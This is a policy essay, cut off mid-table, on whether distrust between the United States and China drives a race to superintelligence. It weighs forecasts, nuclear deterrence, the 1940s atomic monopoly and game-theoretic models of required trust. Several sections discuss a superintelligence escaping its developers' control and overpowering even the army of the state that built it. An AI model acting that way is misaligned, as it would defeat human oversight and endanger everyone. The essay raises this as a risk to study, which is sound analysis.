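# Whether mutual distrust can stabilise a race to superintelligence, and what verification would require

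## Superintelligence, the rivals and the evidence of a race

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. In a race to superintelligence, rivals each hurry to build it first, usually because each fears what the winner could do. Some writers expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. A government that believes this and does not trust its rival to hold back has a reason to hurry, even if it would prefer that nobody build ASI. Arms control has long dealt with whether such governments can still restrain themselves, and what they would first have to be able to check about each other.

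The main rivals are the United States and China. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the first project to build superintelligence would need so many resources that only wealthy states that control AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories could run it. They think the United States and its allies are best placed to do so, and that China may be able to compete.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

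Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold than superintelligence (ASI). It means AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, though Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use a somewhat higher standard, the most competent humans. Writers on the subject often fail to separate AGI from ASI, and the difference matters. Katzke and Futerman chose to write about ASI because a state might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy. In that case, using AGI well could matter more than inventing it, and rivals would have time to catch up.

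The usual reason for expecting ASI soon after AGI is the "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research. As AI systems take over part of the work of designing and testing new ones, better systems arrive sooner and take over more of the work, which brings the next generation sooner still. Rendall and colleagues note that AI could also speed up its own progress by helping to design better chips and produce more of them. If AI took over all of the development work, a system could design and develop its own successor with no human help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this recursive self-improvement in *When AI builds itself*. "We are not there yet," the company wrote, adding that the outcome is not inevitable.

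The loop's speed depends a good deal on physical equipment. Developers train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) by running a very long computation that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. They spread this computation over many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Researchers need this processing power, called compute, for experiments as well as for the final training run. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) explains why AI has to speed up research work by far more than double to double the overall pace. AI progress depends on compute, data and research work, and AI assistants directly add only to the research work. Researchers use up the easiest ideas first, and every later experiment still draws on the same limited stock of chips.

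This dependence on equipment is also why governments can hope to influence the outcome. Chips and data centres are physical, and a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan. Their influence may not last, however. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run better algorithms will let developers reach ASI on widely accessible hardware.

### Capability and forecasts in late 2026

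In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how much of its own research the company now delegates to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps without supervision. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists success rates of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still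 complained about the agents' judgement, though one had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents.

AI can complete tasks without speeding up the field as a whole. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure whether it was having this wider effect at Anthropic. The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the gain. However, METR ran no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Gains on well-defined tasks may also not carry over to research with vague goals.

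That one assessment has moved forecasts a long way. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for "AI 2027", a scenario of rapid AI takeoff. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, its members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's numbers that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now think it likely that 2027 will bring a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down by much. Their methods give different dates for the superhuman researcher, from a median of February 2027 in one version of their model to mid-2028 when they extrapolate from staff reports of their own productivity.

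The forecast deserves attention, but it relies on a speed-up that the forecasters did not expect and have not explained. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at under 4 per cent. They tried to work out where the model had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion. Progress may have been faster than they expected, or a heavily redacted measurement at a single company may overstate it.

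Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029, one that yields AI more competent than any human expert, at around 20 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Their disagreement is about compute. The fast scenario requires AI researchers with a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data to keep finding large efficiencies, through many orders of magnitude, before progress stalls. Erdil thinks the evidence so far does not justify much confidence in that. Kokotajlo expects the limits to disappear once AI does all the research.

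The gap between these two people's estimates matters less to the question of a race than it might seem, because a government that accepted the lower one would still see about a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion within little more than two years. States prepare for less likely threats.

### The security dilemma

States can end up in an arms race that none of them wanted. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe, and the second state's response then makes the first less safe. For example, suppose a nuclear power builds interceptors purely to shield its cities. Its rival deters attack by being able to strike back, and can no longer be sure that enough of its missiles would get through, so it builds more. The first state then orders more interceptors. Both spend a great deal without becoming safer, and this can happen even if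 neither plans to attack.

AI lends itself to the same spiral. Rendall and colleagues point out that states can't count AI capability as they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of it are imprecise and often wrong, so each side is likely to form its own view of who is ahead. Stated intentions may not help much either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". Washington might see this as protection against authoritarian rivals, but Katzke and Futerman observe that it gives China and Russia clear reason to worry about their own security.

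### Are the governments racing?

In the strict sense, a state races to superintelligence when it directs its efforts at building ASI before a rival does. Katzke and Futerman distinguish this from the more ordinary aim of keeping a general lead in technology, which a country can pursue without an ASI project. Much of the public evidence from both the United States and China fits the ordinary aim at least as well.

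The most explicit official call for a race came in 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China but has no power to make policy. The commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, rather than ASI. At the end of that year, Katzke and Futerman found that the idea was gaining influence but had so far had little effect on military or industrial policy.

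President Donald Trump has since made winning a theme. Rendall and colleagues quote his declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States leads China and will continue to lead. His administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, said it wanted global dominance in AI, and has opposed regulation, arguing that it would help competitors. This is the language of a race, but the prize is vague. Trump could just as easily mean sales, chips and military uses of existing systems as superintelligence.

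The administration's conduct is also less consistent than its language. Rendall and colleagues point to its repeated loosening of export controls on powerful chips, including permission for Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the first ASI would decide the balance of power would be unlikely to let its rival buy the means to build one. Export rules can tighten again quickly, so this is weak evidence about future policy. In early 2025 the administration's cost-cutting office also targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, a group that included most of the government's AI staff. A government starting a Manhattan Project for ASI would probably have tried to keep them. Rendall and colleagues also do not see, in either country, the level of secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms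 race.

The Chinese State Council's 2017 development plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is largely about using AI in industry, science and public services. Neither document commits the state to reaching superintelligence before the United States. Chinese companies have been more direct. In September 2025, for example, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap that ends with artificial superintelligence.

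Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They draw on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a scholar of AI policy, who holds that US-associated actors have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is in such a race. Their conclusion is sensible on the public record, and they limit it to how China talks and behaves in public. A state with a secret project would also keep quiet, so China's silence is only limited evidence that it is not racing. The conclusion also dates from October 2026, before the November forecasts. Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers still tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. If that explains Beijing's apparent restraint, a few more months of rapid progress could change its mind.

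### A race between firms

Companies can race without their governments doing so. A laboratory in San Francisco may hurry because it fears losing customers, investors or staff to a local rival, and it would feel that pressure even if China had no AI industry. The field also extends beyond the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, with several projects run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

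The two kinds of race need different remedies. When firms in one country cut corners on safety to keep up with each other, their government can impose the same rules on all of them, so no firm loses its place by complying. No authority can impose such rules on both the United States and China. The remedy for a race between states must therefore be either an agreement that each side can trust the other to keep or a threat that makes racing unattractive.

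The firms' race and the talk of a national one reinforce each other. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has urged "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Much of the lobbying on the Chinese threat comes from the technology industry, and Rendall and colleagues compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign dangers. The industry's commercial motive is a reason to seek other evidence for its warnings, though they may still be true. The fear of falling behind China also gives Washington a reason to leave its companies unregulated. An observer in Beijing who sees American laboratories speeding up and hears the president talk of victory cannot easily tell a commercial contest from a national project. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may not be racing now but could feel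 compelled to start if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

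## Whether the first state to build superintelligence could stop its rivals

States usually survive coming second in an arms race. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and by the 1970s the two arsenals were roughly equal. If the loser of a race to superintelligence could catch up in the same way, governments would have little reason to take large risks to avoid losing. The case for hurrying therefore depends on the belief that the winner could stop the loser from catching up.

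### The case for a decisive lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this belief its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead big enough for "complete world domination", a definition that *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adopts. Bostrom compares how long AI takes to get from roughly human level to superintelligence with how far the leading project is ahead of the next. If the transition takes days or weeks, a project with a lead of a few months will finish before its nearest rival has begun. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will get far enough ahead to dominate. For anything in between, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

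Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of a couple of years, or perhaps only a few months, would then bring "complete dominance" even over nuclear powers. He concludes that the United States and its allies must build superintelligence first. He thinks a treaty would be unstable because each side would be tempted to break it and afraid that the other would.

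Amodei's version has a more political goal. In a 2024 passage that Max Tegmark quotes in *The Hopium Wars*, Amodei proposed that the coalition of democracies use military superiority as a stick and a share of AI's benefits as a carrot, until its adversaries found it better to stop competing. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he imagines 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, working for one country's military. If no other country had anything similar, he writes, the contest would be like "a war between humans and mice". In a June 2026 essay, he keeps the coalition and adds mutual defence with AI. Ideally every country would join, but if some refuse, he wants the members to be able to "contain and outcompete" the repressive ones.

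These versions share four premises:

1. The leader's AI improves faster than its rivals can follow.
2. The leader turns its better AI into military power before the lead closes.
3. That power defeats a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.
4. The leader is willing to use it.

### How long a lead would last

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence could give a state a decisive advantage only if it brought a very rapid or sudden leap in military capability. If the improvement were gradual, other states would have time to build up their own projects and stay roughly level, or to interfere with the leader's.

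How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose one country is six months ahead. If some measure of AI capability doubles once a year, the leader's systems are better by a factor of about 1.4. If an intelligence explosion makes the same measure double every month, they are better by a factor of 64. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of mere months might be enough because those months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. However, the rival's own explosion would start six months later, and the gap would shrink again once the leader's progress slowed. Nobody knows how long the leader's large advantage would last.

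Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would be enough to stop rivals. They picture AI development as a series of numbered capability levels. A state may have to reach level 30 to dominate a state at level 15, so a narrow lead would be worth little. Believers in a decisive advantage seem to assume instead that at some level AI can dominate everything weaker, including AI from the level just below. Wide leads may also be hard to get. If each gain requires more compute and data than the last, pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether AI systems could offset this by finding better algorithms.

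The present gap between the best American and Chinese AI systems is small. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) put it at several months or more, and the company thinks that tighter policy could widen it to between 12 and 24 months by 2028. It is optimistic because of the gap in chip production, citing an analysis which projected that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Since experiments also need compute, Anthropic expects an advantage in chips to lead to an advantage in algorithms, and then to a lasting one in AI. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, because it competes with the Chinese laboratories and campaigns for export controls on chips, but the gap in chip production is large enough to matter even if the estimate is quite inaccurate.

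Anthropic blames part of the narrow gap between American and Chinese models on distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer can copy much of the stronger model's ability without repeating the research behind it. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). The technique is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing products. An unnamed US official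 said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Whichever account is right, a developer can distil only a model it can query. A laboratory that kept its strongest systems for its own research would prevent rivals from catching up this way, and might do so just as an intelligence explosion began. Distillation helps explain why the gap is narrow now, but it is a poor guide to how long a lead in superintelligence would last.

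A rival could steal even a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use, by copying its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of security on which only the top level can defeat the highest-priority operations of a well-resourced state. In 2025, people who had studied the question generally placed AI companies at level two or three. Aschenbrenner expected China to steal either the key algorithms or the weights unless the laboratories improved their security, which is in tension with his confidence that the first state to build superintelligence would dominate. A thief would still need chips to run the stolen model and develop it further. Anthropic cites one estimate that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it could have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Even with a stolen copy, China would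 then have far fewer automated researchers than the United States, so theft might shorten an American lead without ending it.

### Turning better AI into military power

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive technological lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, which he puts 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a state as decisive a military advantage.

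The Gulf War is good evidence of what better weapons can do once an army has them, but not of how quickly an army can get them. The coalition's stealth aircraft and guided bombs had gone through years of design, procurement and training before the war began. The political scientist James Fearon stresses this delay in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Even if AI produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, somebody would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to learn to use the drones. This would involve thousands of small decisions on which people and organisations disagree. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how earlier general-purpose technologies spread into armies and think AI is unlikely to bring military dominance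 quickly. Military strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

Aschenbrenner argues that once AI has solved robotics, robots will build the factories, and production could grow by tens of per cent a year and supply billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors. But he says the leader's economy could take up to a decade to pull far ahead of its rivals, and the lead Anthropic hopes for is one or two years. The leader would have to stop its rivals from building superintelligence for much of that decade, or act decisively with the weapons and factories it already had.

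If there is a fast route from superintelligence to military dominance, it probably starts with cyberattack. Anthropic expects a state with a new capability in targeting, in coordinating swarms or in finding software vulnerabilities to deploy it in "weeks, not years". That is plausible when the capability is software that runs on equipment the armed forces already own. Even Fearon, who is sceptical of most such scenarios, accepts that a state would gain a great deal, at least in the short run, if it could find every hostile intrusion in its own networks while disabling its enemy's command systems. He doesn't know whether this is realistic.

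### Whether nuclear retaliation would still work

A nuclear-armed state can deter an invasion that it could never defeat. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion because it might destroy cities in return. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, a state with superintelligence would have to be able to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop them in flight.

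Submarines and mobile missile launchers are the hardest weapons to destroy because they are hard to find. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, and that swarms of mouse-sized drones could slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces. Fearon replies that an attacker would also have to destroy practically everything at nearly the same moment, using thousands of pieces of hardware, in an operation it could never rehearse. Even one surviving weapon could destroy a city, and an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 separately based weapons would have only about a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all, assuming that the failures are independent.

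The defender can also make a disarming strike harder. Fearon lists decoys, bombers kept in the air and buried weapons. He also relays a suggestion that the nuclear powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. He draws on Edward Geist's argument that combining all the sensor data for such a strike may be computationally intractable, however good the computer.

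The arithmetic above doesn't cover a cyberattack on the command system, which, if it succeeded, could disable the whole force at once without hitting each weapon separately. Fearon expects such damage to be temporary, so the attacker would have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. He also thinks states can protect themselves by separating nuclear systems more rigorously from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes.

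Missile defence is even less likely to succeed. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, of which the defenders intercepted "99%". If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1% would have caused three nuclear explosions. An attacker can also use decoys, or missiles that change course unpredictably. Fearon expects that if a state had a perfect missile shield, its rivals would smuggle small nuclear devices into its cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs, or send them into its ports on unmanned underwater vehicles.

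Amodei has two replies. First, countermeasures may work only for a state with comparably powerful AI, and nobody knows in advance which defences would hold. He still wants nuclear-armed democracies to strengthen their deterrents, but not to rely on them. Second, the leading state might never give its victim a clear occasion to retaliate. A government might not start a nuclear war over a drone swarm, even one that had a good chance of conquering the country. AI surveillance and propaganda might also let an attacker take over a state without a single moment that clearly called for a nuclear response.

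Fearon's auction partly answers the point about drone swarms. A government that is losing its country has a strong reason to raise the bidding, for example with a limited nuclear strike, and the attacker must consider this before it starts. Fearon concedes that mass manipulation would defeat his argument if AI could control minds on a large scale, but he considers that fanciful. He also doubts that anyone can usefully define an intelligence beyond our own. Rendall and colleagues object to setting limits on ASI this way, because a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compare humans speculating about whether ASI could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

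Fearon's argument is the more convincing one for the first year or two after one state builds superintelligence. An attacker would need near certainty that no weapon would survive, but the defender would need only a reasonable chance that a few would survive. His argument is weaker if the lead lasts longer, because it relies on the defender adapting in time, and new submarines take years to build. It also applies only to states with well-protected forces. A country with a few missiles at known sites would be far easier to disarm than Russia or the United States.

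### Willingness to use the advantage, and the atomic monopoly

A state that could dominate the world might choose not to. Aschenbrenner admits he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions, but he thinks its record is too bad to take the risk. Much of that record, like most of what Amodei cites, concerns how the Communist Party treats people inside China. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes a critique in Current Affairs, a magazine of the American left, which objects that how authoritarian a country is at home is a separate matter from whether it is aggressive abroad. That is a fair objection to the domestic evidence, but Aschenbrenner also points to a matter of foreign policy, China's stated aims towards a neighbour, evidently Taiwan.

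Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union exploded one in August 1949, so this period is a partial test of whether a leading state could stop its rivals. Some prominent people wanted the United States to use its monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy any potential enemy's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The United States proposed international control in 1946 without an ultimatum, and the Soviet Union refused.

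The American atomic monopoly was much weaker than it looked. In *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), the historian David Alan Rosenberg counts two bombs in the American stockpile at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and fifty in mid-1948. None was ready for use. A team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one, and only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The United States had few forces to resist that advance because it had sent most of its wartime army home.

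American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested their first one the next month. It was closely based on an American design that Soviet spies, above all Klaus Fuchs, had passed to Moscow. The United States misjudged its lead partly because the Soviets were copying its work, as with AI.

Since the United States could not have dominated the Soviet Union in those years, its restraint is weak evidence of what a state would do if it could. The early 1950s are somewhat better evidence. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had far fewer and could deliver few of them to American cities. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950 as a weapon of dictators, and the Eisenhower administration rejected it too. Moral objections played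 some part in this, as did the prospect of tens of millions of deaths and a Soviet occupation of Western Europe. A state with superintelligence might be able to disable its rival's weapons or data centres without killing many people, in which case the strongest practical reasons for American restraint would not apply.

### Whether the winner would be in control

A state can use superintelligence against its rivals only if it controls the superintelligence. This is Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main reply to anyone who expects an intelligence explosion to let the first state stop its rivals. The faster AI systems design their successors, the less time developers have to check what those successors will do. The speed that would give one state a commanding lead therefore also makes it more likely that no state will control the superintelligence. Tegmark goes further and calls the contest a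 "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes, because he believes that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

Amodei regards loss of control as a real risk but rejects the argument from first principles that it is inevitable, or even probable. Aschenbrenner also takes the risk seriously, and sees it as another reason to get well ahead. He argues that a country with a two-year lead could pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make its systems safer, which a country with a two-month lead could not do. This is sensible, but the leader would need the same months to build weapons and defeat its rivals' deterrents, so a lead long enough for one purpose may be too short for both.

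Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect a state that is falling behind to consider sabotage or even an attack on the leader's data centres. They admit that none of their doubts is conclusive and lower their estimate of the benefits of winning only modestly, which seems about right. A decisive advantage is possible, but it requires a long lead, secure laboratories, fast conversion into military power and reliable control of the AI, and some of these conflict. Anthropic wants the United States to stay ahead, but warns that the word "race" can give a false impression of a finish line.

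### A real advantage and a feared one

Fearon concludes that there is less reason to race, or to take other costly and extreme measures, than many people suppose. His conclusion can reduce the pressure to race only if the governments concerned accept it, and they will have to act before anyone knows whether a rival's AI advantage is real. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe and expect about the technology, even when they are wrong.

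Even fairly sceptical leaders could be afraid. Suppose officials in Beijing gave each of the four premises only an even chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true. They would then put the chance of American domination at one in sixteen. Few governments would accept that risk to their independence if they thought they could reduce it by building ASI first or by stopping the Americans from building it. American officials could make the same calculation about China. Rendall and colleagues warn that, in a crisis, even unjustified worries about a disarming strike could make states quick to use their weapons. Fearon agrees that mutual fear of this kind is a more likely danger than a planned attack.

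Missile defence has already led a state to build weapons because it feared a rival's future advantage. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty that limited such defences, and later deployed 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, far too few to stop a Russian attack. Russian leaders worried about the defences that might follow. Fearon notes that this worry seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a fast, nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel long distances underwater, where missile interceptors can't reach it.

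## Why distrust can make racing rational

A government that fears its rival may build superintelligence first can race or hold back, and it must choose without knowing what the rival will do. Game theorists analyse such choices by giving each side a number, called a payoff, for every combination of actions, with higher payoffs for outcomes that side prefers. Whether a race follows depends on which option a state prefers if its rival holds back and which it prefers if its rival races.

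### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a race. In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) sees the United States and China in this position over military AI. Both would be safer with restraint, but each speeds up to avoid falling victim to the other.

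*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, gives a simple example with nuclear weapons. Building the weapons lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a state that has them when its rival does not can take 2 from the rival. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
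| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 2 by holding back. A therefore builds in either case, and so does B, which leaves both at −1 when they could have had 0 by both holding back. Trust can't help them, because each state would build even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself and racing if the other races. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think competition between the United States and China looks more like a stag hunt than a race, though their "stag" consists largely of trade and the avoidance of dangerous mistakes. Katzke and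 Futerman apply the game to ASI itself, with these payoffs:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Katzke and Futerman's printed table describes a trust dilemma only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.)

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is for both states to race. The trust dilemma also has a second equilibrium, in which both hold back. Two states in a trust dilemma may still race, even though both would much rather hold back, because each expects the other to race.

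Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *t*. Holding back is then worth 10*t* to A on average, while racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*). The two are equal when *t* is 1/9, or about 11 per cent. This is A's required trust, the lowest probability of B holding back at which A's own best choice is to hold back too.

The required trust is as low as 11 per cent because Katzke and Futerman chose a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* has a standard stag hunt with the same payoffs except for a 3 in place of the 10, and this raises the required trust to 50 per cent. Establishing that a race is a trust dilemma therefore shows only that some level of trust would be enough for restraint, and that level could be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent.

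### Why racing might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman reach the trust dilemma by accepting, for the sake of argument, what advocates of racing believe. They suppose that the first state to build ASI gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand what ASI could do and put their own survival first. They argue that, under these assumptions, racing exposes a state to three dangers.

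One risk of racing is war, because a rival that expects to lose its independence has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The leading state could avoid an attack if its rivals did not understand the stakes, but then they would not be racing and it would have no need to race either. It could try to hide the project, but a superintelligence project would probably need too much energy, equipment and staff to stay secret. Its rivals might also hold off because they thought they could win, but a race that close would leave the leader no spare time for safety. If rivals can steal the leader's work, it loses its lead, and if they cannot, they have more reason to attack.

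Another danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate its probability, but like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they think that progress fast enough to produce a decisive advantage would make it more likely. Loss of control would also be more harmful, because a system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the state that built it.

Even a state that kept control of its ASI could lose its political system. The company, official or agency in charge of the ASI would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far easier. The United States might race to protect liberal democracy from China and end up losing it at home. The public would have little chance to prevent this if the project were built quickly and in secret.

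These are good reasons for both states to prefer that neither races, but weaker reasons for either to hold back alone, because its rival might then build ASI and expose it to much the same dangers. Katzke and Futerman show how this can lead a state to race. Suppose the United States is close to building ASI and believes that doing so carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control in a way that threatens human survival. It also believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI if the United States does not. A Chinese ASI would either escape control or put the United States at China's mercy, and a state that puts its survival first may count these as equally bad. If it does, building ASI halves the risk of such an outcome from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, so the United States builds it.

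The example is still a trust dilemma. If the United States knew that China would hold back, it would hold back too, because it would prefer no risk to a 10 per cent risk. But without that knowledge, it would have to be at least 90 per cent sure that China would hold back before doing the same, compared with 11 per cent in the table. The threshold is so much higher because the example treats building ASI as real protection against China. In the table, a state that races against a racing rival gets 1, hardly better than the 0 it would get by holding back alone.

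Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". That is right given the payoffs in their table, but under the beliefs in their example, the United States would need strong evidence about a rival it distrusts. How strong the evidence must be depends largely on whether racing would make a state much safer when its rival is racing too.

### When the gain from racing exceeds the shared risk

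*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, presents a model that produces either game, depending on how the benefits of winning compare with the risks. It concerns AGI rather than ASI. Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The model assumes that exactly one of them will develop AGI. Neither can choose to prevent it, so restraint in this model means building AGI more carefully.

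The model needs only four quantities:

- *A* is the value of developing AGI first.
- *B* is the value of coming second, which is positive because the second country can still use the technology.
- *x* is the chance that a careful country comes first against one that accelerates. It is less than a half. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- *c* is a cost that both countries bear if either of them accelerates. It covers catastrophes such as uncontrolled AGI, new weapons of mass destruction or a great-power war.

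If its rival is careful, a country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, and so gains *g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If the rival is already accelerating, the country gains the same amount by joining in, because its chance rises from *x* to 0.5. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *g* is larger than *c*, and a trust dilemma (which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game) when *c* is larger.

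Abraham and colleagues do not calculate required trust, but it follows from their model. Accelerating gains a country *g* whatever its rival does. It adds the cost *c* only if the rival would have held back, because otherwise both countries bear that cost anyway. If the rival holds back with probability *t*, the expected extra cost of accelerating is *t* × *c*. Restraint is at least as good as accelerating when *t* × *c* is at least *g*, so required trust is *g*/*c*.

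Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. The gain from racing is then 0.3 × 80, or 24. The table shows one country's expected payoffs for three values of the shared cost.

| Shared cost *c* | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 74 | 26 | 50 | No level is enough |
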